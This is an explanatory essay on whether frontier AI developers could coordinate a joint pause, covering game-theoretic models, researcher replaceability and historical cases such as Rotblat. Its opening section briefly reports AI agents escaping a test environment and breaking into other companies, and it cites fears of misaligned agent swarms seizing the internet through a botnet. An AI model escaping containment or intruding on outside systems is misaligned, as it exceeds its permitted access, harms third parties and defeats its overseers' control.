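# Coordination among AI developers and common knowledge of a joint stop

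## What is the argument for stopping together?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Some of their employees and leaders believe the systems they are building could do enormous harm, perhaps even kill everyone. One reason they give for continuing is that stopping alone would change nothing, because others would carry on. They say they would slow down or stop if everyone did.

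The argument depends on the difference between a *joint stop* and a *unilateral stop*. In a joint stop, all frontier developers halt the same specified work at the same time and on the same terms, for a set period or until some condition is met. In a unilateral stop, one researcher, company or country halts without assurance that others will.

For years few people took slowing or pausing AI development seriously. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that even people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed slowing it down. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from and nobody could say what to do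 with the extra time.

The question of stopping together became practical in 2026, when AI systems were doing much of the work of building AI and some of them attacked computers outside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the first dates. On April 7 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and it became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause worldwide. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. A week later more than a thousand employees of rival developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a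 slowdown. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* recounts that on September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days the heads of several companies said publicly that development had to slow. On November 30 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had put off a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

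### The argument in steps

People put the argument in different ways, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Building AI systems more capable than today's, at today's speed, may end in catastrophe.
2. If one researcher quits, somebody else does the work.
3. If one company stops, its rivals overtake it, and the rivals may be less careful.
4. Many researchers and company leaders would stop if all the others stopped too.
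5. So what they lack is assurance about the others.

The argument begins with the claim that AI may cause a catastrophe, which need not be certain. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. A person could accept that estimate and keep working while wishing that everyone would stop. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a policy group, give most weight to the risk of AI systems taking over AI research itself. This could bring forward dangers such as engineered viruses before anyone has a defence, and leave people with less oversight of what the systems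 do. Fist and Khan also concede that the evidence on how far automation has sped up AI progress is still unclear.

Steps 2 and 3 each contain two claims: that the work would go on anyway, which would make stopping alone useless, and that less responsible people would do it, which would make stopping alone harmful. A 2023 essay in Time described the second fear as the belief that if "we" (a country or a single laboratory) do not sprint, someone less responsible will. Evidence that a departing researcher has a ready successor supports the first claim but doesn't show whether the successor would be less responsible.

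For companies, the case for step 3 rests on competition. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. If it did so today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI systems could do all of its research, thousands of copies working around the clock might do several months' worth in that time, and the gap would keep growing. OpenAI's policy already reflects step 3. Rodriguez notes that the company revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

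Yet companies do sometimes stop alone for short periods. OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). So step 3 must be a claim about how long a company can stop alone before the delay ruins it, and nobody seems to have estimated that.

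The evidence for step 4 is mostly what people say. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered, "I think so." Shapira replays the clip in the episode *Special Report*, which also shows that such a remark settles little. When someone posted that he would probably press a "magic button" for a coordinated slowdown, a policy lead at Google DeepMind replied with a mocking meme, and Shapira asked whether Hassabis spoke for the company at all.

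The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) gives a more cynical reading, observing that a pause in development is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue. A promise to stop if everyone else does also requires nothing of the company while the others carry on.

### Researchers, companies and countries

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same reasoning at three levels in a post against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that worried employees should quit, worried companies should stop and worried countries should restrict AI, whatever the others do. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the list and defends much of what Alexander attacks.

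Solving the problem at one level may not solve it at the next. If every researcher at Anthropic agreed to stop, nobody inside the company would take over the work, so step 2 would no longer apply there. But OpenAI and Google would continue, so step 3 would still apply in full. If all the American companies stopped, the same objection would apply to China. Agreements carry over more easily from higher levels to lower ones. A law that binds every company in a country also settles the matter for the researchers who work there, but a pact among researchers doesn't bind any government.

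The obstacles also differ for researchers, companies and countries. A researcher who quits may give up valuable stock. Companies that agree to limit progress run into legal trouble, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Countries need a way to check on each other.

Step 4 could also be true of companies but false of their governments, because the two groups may be in different situations. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players and finds four possible situations. In the first three, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to catch up. Only the fourth matches the argument here, because both players would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit its pause.

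Debates about a joint stop by countries often turn into arguments about a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, one speaker repeatedly proposes a mutual, enforceable agreement with China, while the other keeps objecting to a unilateral pause that nobody has proposed.

### What would stop

Almost nobody in this debate wants to switch off the models that people already use. Rodriguez points out that companies could cease building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would work as before. Beyond that, "stop" may cover quite different work:

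- **Training runs.** These are the long computations that produce a new model, and the first and costliest stage is pretraining. Anthropic's delay covers only this stage. It moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued, as Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports.
- **Releases.** A company can keep a model from the public and still use it. Fist and Khan note that developers appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, so a halt to releases alone would leave the race going indoors.
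- **Capability research.** Small experiments turn up better methods without any giant training run. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, treats this as the main choice in designing a pause: a company can halt frontier training runs only, or halt small-scale capability research as well. If the research carries on, the first training run after the pause will start from better methods, and some of the delay disappears.
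- **AI systems doing AI research.** A company could bar its newest models from working on their successors while its human researchers continued.

A *stop* halts the specified work. A *pause* is a stop intended to end at a date or when some condition is met, and nearly every proposed joint stop is a pause. A *slowdown* lets the work continue at a lower rate. Amodei uses the word "pacing" and says explicitly that it does not mean halting model training. According to Exame, he considers a general halt neither workable nor desirable. Grace uses "slowing down" more broadly, to include moving effort from dangerous to safer work and halting whole categories of research until somebody can show that they are safe, which for some systems might mean halting permanently.

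Slowdowns and stops overlap in practice, because a slowdown can include stops. Rodriguez describes two designs for a slowdown. A speed limit caps the computing power that a company may use for a single model and raises the cap gradually. A checkpoint lets companies build freely until a model reaches a dangerous capability, then requires them to stop until they can show that the model is under control.

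This matters for step 4 because someone who supports a slowdown may not support a stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of the July letter, as saying that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Counting such people as willing to stop if others do would overstate support for a joint stop. A joint stop also needs one definition that fits every company, whereas Irving observes that a company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams.

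### A game with two players

Game theory offers a way to check whether step 5 follows from the steps before it. A *game* is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one party.

Grace starts with a simple arms race in which two parties, A and B, each decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit. If only one party builds, it takes all ten of the other's units. She then adds a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds. In a disaster, both parties lose ten units; otherwise, the original rules apply. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

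| A | B | Plain arms race | With a 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| builds | passes | 9, −10 | −1, −10 |
| passes | builds | −10, 9 | −10, −1 |
| builds | builds | −1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the plain arms race, if B passes, A gets 9 by building and 0 by passing. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −10 by passing. Building is therefore a *dominant choice* for A, meaning that it is better whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both build and end up at −1, though both would have preferred 0. That result is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Assurance doesn't help here, because even if A knew for certain that B would pass, A would still gain nine units by building.

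With the danger included, a party that builds alone loses one unit and then has even odds of losing or winning ten, for an average of −1. Now A does best to pass if B passes (0 against −1) and to build if B builds (−6 against −10). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both pass and one where both build. Which one A should aim for depends entirely on what A expects B to do. Step 5 describes this situation.

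Grace says she made up the numbers, and human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of some research. But whether assurance helps still depends on the odds of disaster. If disaster is very unlikely, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again and assurance does nothing. If disaster is nearly certain, passing is best whatever the other party does, so nobody needs assurance. Step 5 holds only between these extremes.

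The free-rider problem is therefore a different game from this one. In a free-rider problem, the group gains if everyone acts, but each member gains by not acting. Tim Juvshik, a philosopher at Clemson University, wrote in 2023 that AI research exemplifies this problem. A free rider would keep building after the others had stopped, but step 4 is the claim that many developers would not.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

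In the game with the danger, A and B each pass if they expect the other to pass. So A has to consider both whether B is willing to pass and whether B believes that A is willing, because even a willing B will build if it doubts that A is willing.

Suppose a lawyer separately emails each of the twenty tenants in a building to say that the last rent increase was illegal. Every tenant now knows this, but none of them knows whether the neighbours got the same email, so a tenant who would refuse the increase only if others did too pays it. The tenants have *mutual knowledge*, which means that everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. If the lawyer instead tells them at a meeting in the lobby, each tenant hears it, sees the others hear it, and sees that they have all noticed one another. They learn nothing more about the rent, but they now have *common knowledge*, which means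 that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

After the meeting, the tenants share the knowledge that the increase was illegal, but they still don't know whether their neighbours will refuse to pay it. Somebody has to ask for a show of hands, and even then the tenants who raise their hands are only promising to refuse.

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), because it helps establish common knowledge "about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A further step would be a public count of who would stop, on what terms, and how many others would have to stop too.

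### Where the argument can fail

Step 2 fails if good researchers are so scarce that losing one slows the work, or if the replacement is just as careful. Step 4 fails if the developers are in something like the plain arms race, where a company that says it would stop with the others would instead use their stop to get ahead.

Step 5 can fail in more ways. Developers may need more confidence in one another before they stop than any public statement could give them. Researchers may misjudge what their own colleagues want, in which case part of the problem is a lack of information. A promise to stop may be unreliable if nobody can inspect a rival's data centre. Or developers may not believe in the danger. Grace points out that the world needs no treaty to stop people eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and if building AI were as plainly bad for the builder, spreading good information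 might be enough.

The steps also leave out a middle option between stopping alone for good and waiting for everyone to stop. Irving proposes that one company stop first and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. If that works, steps 2 and 3 could both be true and still be a poor reason to continue.

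## Is a researcher who leaves replaced by someone less cautious?

Researchers who worry about AI and keep building it often give step 2 as their reason: if they quit, somebody else would do the work, probably with less care. But how quickly they would be replaced is separate from how careful the replacement would be. A company might fill the post within a month with someone just as worried, in which case leaving would change very little. If it instead searched for a year and hired someone reckless, leaving would delay the work by a year but put a worse colleague in the post afterwards.

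*Replaceability* is the degree to which others take over the work of a person or company that leaves. Economists know a fair amount about it, but much less about how cautious the successors are.

### An old excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover criticized this reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in *Etyka*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, or a torturer in the police force of apartheid South Africa, because there is always another applicant for those jobs. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse from them, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences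 will find it hard to say why, since the consequences seem to be the same whoever takes the job.

Glover doesn't think it works to answer the scientist by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that "the same" has to include the relevant facts. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted a weapons job that an equally qualified biologist would otherwise take. Nothing would change, as the scientist said. Leaving out how other people will behave changes the answer, but following that answer can be disastrous. A country that asks what would happen if every country disarmed may disarm alone, and an enemy may then destroy it. People who fear a unilateral stop in AI have much the same worry.

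Glover has more success against a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, so each plainly harms someone. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit does noticeable harm, but the villagers still end up with no lunch. Glover concludes that a hundredth of a harm counts as a hundredth, not as zero. This answers the researcher who says that one engineer among thousands makes no difference, but not the researcher who has a successor waiting, because the successor would make the same contribution.

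For that case Glover relies mostly on side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful work, whereas the other applicants probably weren't choosing jobs by usefulness. Refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job planning to do as little as possible without getting fired, but he doubts that anyone can keep up such a pretence for years without becoming dishonest in other parts of life. Finally, when people pay attention to how many others are doing something, one more refusal can lead to further refusals, much as one more seller can feed a run on a currency. Glover calls these effects spirals, and nobody can predict where one will start.

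Side effects can also favour taking the job. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, little influence and hardly any chance of other work, and admits that working at the weapons laboratory may then be the better choice on balance.

Some readers will object to deciding this way at all. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something similar, arguing that people lose their integrity if they treat their own moral revulsion as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh. Glover replies that following the principle can mean avoiding personal wrongdoing while other people suffer as a result. He adds that we can admire someone for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake.

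A researcher who accepts the Solzhenitsyn principle can resign without asking who comes next, but everyone else needs to know whether the excuse that somebody else will take the job is true. Glover grants that it is true for the scientist in his example. Economics gives a reason to doubt that it is ever completely true.

### How much of the work comes back

When a worker leaves a field, employers have one fewer person to choose from. They have to pay a little more to attract someone new to the work, and at the higher wage they want slightly fewer people, so the worker who left is only partly replaced.

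How partial depends on two numbers. The *elasticity of supply*, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. The *elasticity of demand*, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of people that employers want falls when pay rises by 1%. Suppose a field has L workers and one withdraws. Pay then rises by some small fraction x. The rise brings in e_s × x × L new people, so the field is short by one person minus that number. Employers meanwhile reduce the number they want by e_d × x × L. Pay stops rising when the two match:

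1 − e_s × x × L = e_d × x × L

This gives x × L = 1 / (e_s + e_d), so total employment falls by

e_d / (e_s + e_d).

If the elasticity of labor supply (e_s) is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand (e_d) is 1, one researcher's departure reduces employment by 1 / 1.5, or about two thirds of a post. These values are illustrative, not estimates for AI researchers. In a field of a thousand people, each departure raises pay by about 0.07%, which is enough to attract one newcomer for every three people who leave. A demand elasticity of 1 describes employers with a fixed payroll, who can afford 1% fewer people when pay rises by 1%.

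At the extremes, the excuse is either entirely true or entirely false. If e_s is very large, as for a job that many people want and almost anyone can do, the loss is close to zero. If e_s is zero, because nobody else can do the work whatever the pay, the field loses the whole post. A higher e_d has the opposite effect and increases the loss. Employers who will pay whatever it takes to keep their headcount (e_d near zero) replace the leaver almost completely, provided that higher pay attracts anyone at all. Employers who won't raise pay at all lose the whole post.

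All of this applies to the whole field rather than to one company. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is still working in the field, and if OpenAI fills the vacancy by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy. The supply of researchers barely grows at first, because hardly anyone can retrain in a month, but over five years universities can train thousands of new researchers. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should therefore care mostly about the short-run replacement rate, which is lower than the long-run rate.

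### When someone suddenly disappears

Replacement is hard to measure from resignations, because people often resign for reasons connected with how their employer is doing. Economists have avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social-security records to follow firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees after about 34,000 such deaths between 1980 and 2007. The workers who died were under 65, worked full time and had no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years, which rules out many slow illnesses. The study compares each firm with a similar one that employed a surviving worker of the same age, sex and education and with similar pay.

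A year after the death, the firms were short by 0.34 of a worker on average. By the second year the gap was 0.12, and after that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The firms hired 0.40 extra people in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third, and their remaining staff became slightly more likely to stay. Those staff also earned about 0.6% more in the year after the death. Jäger and colleagues fitted a model of hiring to these results and estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary.

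This result carries over poorly to AI laboratories, though it appears to support the excuse, since after two or three years the firms had as many workers as if nobody had died. The average worker who died earned about €32,000 and had roughly an apprenticeship's worth of education. Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they count a firm as fully recovered even if it hired someone half as good. They also followed only firms that stayed in business throughout, and a firm may have taken its new worker from another firm.

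Some of their results are weak evidence that scarce skills are harder to replace. Where few people locally did the dead worker's job, colleagues in the same occupation got a larger pay rise, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, as you would expect if those colleagues depended on someone the firm couldn't quickly replace.

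Eminent scientists are a closer comparison. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using an algorithm that groups papers by topic, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a scientist's death, papers in the subfield by former coauthors fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The two groups' combined output rose by about 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The counts exclude the dead scientist's own papers, so they can't show whether anybody made up for those.

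The people who entered the field after the star's death were mostly outsiders from other fields rather than the star's rivals. They drew on a different body of research and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. That the newcomers did different work is some evidence that it matters who holds a senior post. If a leading AI researcher has steered colleagues away from risky methods, that influence may end when the researcher leaves, even if the number of papers or models stays the same.

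Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as "big science", where equipment is so costly that a few large teams make up the whole field. Frontier AI closely resembles this. An outsider with a fresh idea can't just train a frontier model, because the companies decide who gets to use the computers.

Neither study measured anyone's caution. Jäger and colleagues found that new hires were older and more experienced than the firm's usual recruits, and so more like the worker who had died, but workers of similar age and experience aren't necessarily equally cautious.

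### Who leaves, who stays and who applies

A researcher who resigns over the danger is almost by definition more worried than most, so a successor picked at random from the field would probably be less worried. The people who actually apply may be less worried still, because those who share the researcher's fears may not want to work there. This is a *selection effect*, in which people choose to join or leave a group, so those who remain are not typical of its earlier members.

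A successor is probably less cautious on average, but leaving may still reduce harm, because the successor may do only part of the work. Let f be the share of the work that others take over, and let k be how many times as much harm a successor would do as the leaver for the same amount of work. Leaving leads to f × k times as much harm as staying, so it is better whenever f × k is less than 1. In the illustrative example, f is one third, so a successor would have to do more than three times as much harm for the same work before leaving made things worse. If others take over 90% of the work, a successor who is only 12% more harmful is enough to make leaving worse.

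The size of k depends on how much freedom the job allows. An engineer who makes training code run faster speeds up the next model by the same amount whether or not they worry about the risks, so k is close to 1. Someone who decides whether a model is safe to release has far more room to be careless, so k can be further from 1.

Resignations by safety staff need to be assessed differently. *Capability researchers* make models more powerful, while *safety researchers* test them for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to control them. If a safety researcher's work does good, an unfilled post is a loss and a quick replacement is welcome. A wave of resignations could therefore help or hurt, depending on who leaves.

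The numbers in this example are all made up. A company has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and 90 of the capability researchers and 80 of the safety researchers are seriously worried. In one scenario, half of the worried people in each group leave, and new hires make up for a third of the loss. In the other, 20 star capability researchers leave, each of whom accounts for 1% of the company's progress and can't be replaced for now. Five safety researchers leave with them, and the company quickly replaces four.

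| Scenario | Group | People who leave | Newcomers | Change in work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the worried leave | Capability | 45 of 900 | 15 | −3% |
| Half of the worried leave | Safety | 40 of 100 | about 13 | −27% |
| Stars walk out | Capability | 20 of 900 | 0 | −20% |
| Stars walk out | Safety | 5 of 100 | 4 | −1% |

When half of the worried researchers leave, the company loses more than a quarter of its safety work and hardly slows down. If none of their replacements is worried, the share of worried researchers also drops from 17% to 9%, so fewer people can object to the next risky decision. When the star researchers leave, the company loses a fifth of its progress and almost none of its safety work, so it makes little sense to give both groups the same advice.

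Safety work is hard to separate from capability work, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, came partly out of safety research. It also made chatbots far more useful, and so easier to sell. If a safety team's main effect is to reassure customers and regulators while the company speeds up, losing 27% of the team's work may do very little harm.

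### The physicist who left Los Alamos

The best-known case of one person leaving is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. He began experiments in Liverpool in late 1939. He said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he quieted his conscience by reasoning that the threat of retaliation might deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944.

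Joseph Rotblat described his departure from the Manhattan Project in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked during an evening with friends that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, so Rotblat saw no reason to stay. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, nobody else left the project on moral grounds.

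The project went on without him and tested a bomb in July 1945, with no sign that his departure delayed it. He was one physicist among many on a wartime project with an enormous budget, so his case is close to the extreme where the employer pays whatever it takes and the work continues.

Rotblat later asked why others had stayed when so many had joined out of fear of a German bomb. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. In Rotblat's view, these were the scientists with a conscience, and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is a warning about step 4, because people can sincerely say they're building something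 only because a rival is, and carry on after the rival has stopped.

Rotblat couldn't have rallied the colleagues who agreed with him. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of being a spy. Even after its evidence was discredited, they insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reports that they threatened him with arrest. His official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His departure therefore couldn't have the effect on colleagues at Los Alamos that Glover counted in favour of refusing.

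After leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat moved into medical physics, helped to set up the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear danger, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. An AI researcher who resigns today can often say why, so the resignation is a public signal as well as a loss of labour for the developer.

### Scarce researchers and automated research

Scott Alexander thinks that top AI researchers have much more power than Rotblat had. Writing on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, he called them "nearly irreplaceable" and put their value at tens of millions of dollars each, in contrast to workers whose employer can always find replacements. He argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, the company would want to negotiate, and he bases his proposal for staff organisations on this. If he's right, step 2 is false for top researchers.

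High pay alone doesn't show how much is lost when a researcher leaves. A salary in the tens of millions suggests both that few people can do the work and that companies badly want them. Scarcity means a low e_s, which makes the loss larger. But a company that will pay almost anything has a low e_d, and it reduces the loss by bidding until it hires somebody. If both elasticities were 0.1, the loss would be half a post, less than in the earlier example with more ordinary numbers. That figure counts only posts, and if the replacement is half as productive as the person who left, three quarters of that person's work is lost.

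Alexander's claim that frontier researchers are hard to replace en masse is better supported. In the German firms, Jäger and colleagues estimated that each extra hire costs more the faster a firm is hiring, so losing ten people at once should cost more than ten times as much as losing one. Colleagues can also cover for one missing person, but not if everyone who understands a training run has left. Ten researchers who leave together may therefore slow a company down more than ten who leave one at a time over several years.

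Safety researchers probably have less of this power. Alexander reports that OpenAI fired three of them in October after accusing them of leaking information, and that the accusations now seem false. Whatever the reason, the company was willing to do without them.

Capability researchers' leverage may not last either. Alexander warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could start making them obsolete "as soon as next year". A company could then make up for a resignation by buying computing power to run another thousand copies of a model. The supply of research labour would be extremely elastic, so a departure would barely slow the company's research. It would also leave fewer people inside to notice a danger and object.

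Some researchers may keep their leverage for longer than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code doesn't show who chose which experiments to run. As long as models write the code and people still choose the experiments, more work depends on each choice, and the few people who make those choices become harder to replace. Their leverage could keep growing until shortly before it disappears, while researchers who mainly write code would lose theirs much sooner.

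## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Journalists and researchers often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Axios called the companies' position a "classic" case in July 2026, and the label is also in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the label is right, the developers face something like Grace's plain arms race, where assurance doesn't help, and step 5 of the argument is wrong.

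Her version with a 50% chance of disaster is a *stag hunt*, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other doesn't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In this game, the parties can achieve a joint stop by assuring each other that they will stop, because a party that trusts the others to stop has no reason to keep going.

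Parties who play a prisoner's dilemma only once need something to change the payoffs before they will cooperate. In Grace's plain arms race, a party that builds alone gains nine units. If a government fined every builder ten units, passing would become the better choice whatever the other party did. Parties who face each other repeatedly may cooperate without a government, since each can threaten to answer a defection with later defections.

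The usual descriptions of the AI race fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios explained its label by saying that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that a company slowing alone risks defeat. That is true in both games. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 remark by Amodei that he would prefer a pause that every company joined, but a player in either game would prefer that too. To tell the games apart, we need to know whether a company would still want to build once all its rivals had stopped.

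### Four payoffs and a threshold

A 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a small model in which two developers each decide whether to build a superhuman AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If the winner of the race has a safe system, it gains W at the loser's expense, so the loser gets −W. With probability q, the *doom probability*, the winner loses control of its system and both get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system finished determines both payoffs.

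Writing |D| for the size of the catastrophe, one developer's payoffs are:

- **Both stop:** 0.
- **It builds alone:** it wins for certain, so it gets (1 − q)W − q|D|.
- **It stops and the other builds:** it loses for certain, so it gets −(1 − q)W − q|D|.
- **Both build:** the even chances of W and −W cancel out, which leaves −q|D|.

If the other developer builds, building is better than stopping by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless doom is certain. If the other developer stops, building alone is better than stopping only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|. Rearranged, that means q is less than

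q* = W / (W + |D|).

Below the threshold q*, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would rather stop together than race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above q*, each developer wants to do what the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1%. The table shows the first case on either side of the threshold, in units of W.

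| What the developer does | What the other does | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | stops | 0 | 0 |
| builds | stops | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| stops | builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| builds | builds | −0.45 | −1.8 |

q* doesn't depend on the loser's payoff. A developer gets that payoff if it stops while the other builds, so it doesn't affect whether a developer wants to build once the other has stopped. If losing were ten times worse than in this table, the threshold would still be 10%.

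### A company that trusts itself

The post's author thinks most heads of Western AI companies worry enough to be above the threshold, noting that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But a company's temptation to break a joint stop depends on how dangerous it thinks its own system would be, and a company head can believe that AI in general has a 10% chance of ending in disaster while thinking their own company's system is much less likely to cause one.

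Suppose two companies each put their own doom probability at 5% and the other's at 20%, again with |D| = 9W. By its own estimates, each would get +0.5W from building alone and −2.6W from stopping while the other built. If both built, each would expect the average of the two, −1.05W. Both companies therefore prefer a joint stop to the race, but each would break the stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both think the race has a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is above the 10% threshold.

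Step 3 of the argument for continuing makes this worse. The more strongly a company believes that it should keep going because its rivals are less careful, the less credible its promise to stop with them is.

A joint stop could also increase the temptation to build alone. A company might put the danger at 15% in a race, where it has to hurry, but at 8% if its rivals had stopped and it could take its time. Building alone would then be worth +0.2W. Someone who says that racing is too dangerous may therefore still think that building without a race is worth the risk.

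These examples make me-first reasoning look natural, but they don't show how common it is. Each company's own estimate of the danger if it alone kept building would settle the question, but nobody has published those estimates.

### What a stop gives up

The threshold also depends on how W compares with |D|. A commenter on the post suggested that winning could be worth as much as doom is bad, or more, to someone who imagines the winner shaping the whole future of the universe. If W equals |D|, q* rises to 50%. The commenter doubted that decision-makers reason this way, but suggested that an older person might have a more ordinary motive, since getting superhuman AI soon could let them live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials don't seem to consider this, though heads of AI companies might.

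Longer lives differ from the spoils of a race because the loser might get them too. To include this, add a benefit b that everyone receives from a safe system, whoever builds it. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)(W + b) − q|D|, and the threshold becomes

q* = (W + b) / (W + b + |D|).

With |D| = 9W and b = W, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, and a third kind of game appears. If both build, each now expects (1 − q)b − q|D|, which is positive when q is below 10%. In that range, both would rather race than never build, so neither wants a joint stop. Game theorists call this *Deadlock*.

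A pause postpones these benefits rather than giving them up, so b should count only what people lose by waiting. But the race may start again when the pause ends. In the original model, a company that puts q at 20% would keep to a permanent joint stop, because building alone is worth −1.0W. If it expects a pause to end in another race that is just as dangerous, keeping to the pause is worth −1.8W, so it does better to build now while the others wait.

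For this company, the pause holds only if people use the time to reduce the danger from 20% to below about 11% before the race resumes, assuming that W and D stay the same. An agreement about what happens after the pause, such as building the first superhuman system together, could make that requirement easier to meet.

### One company that won't stop

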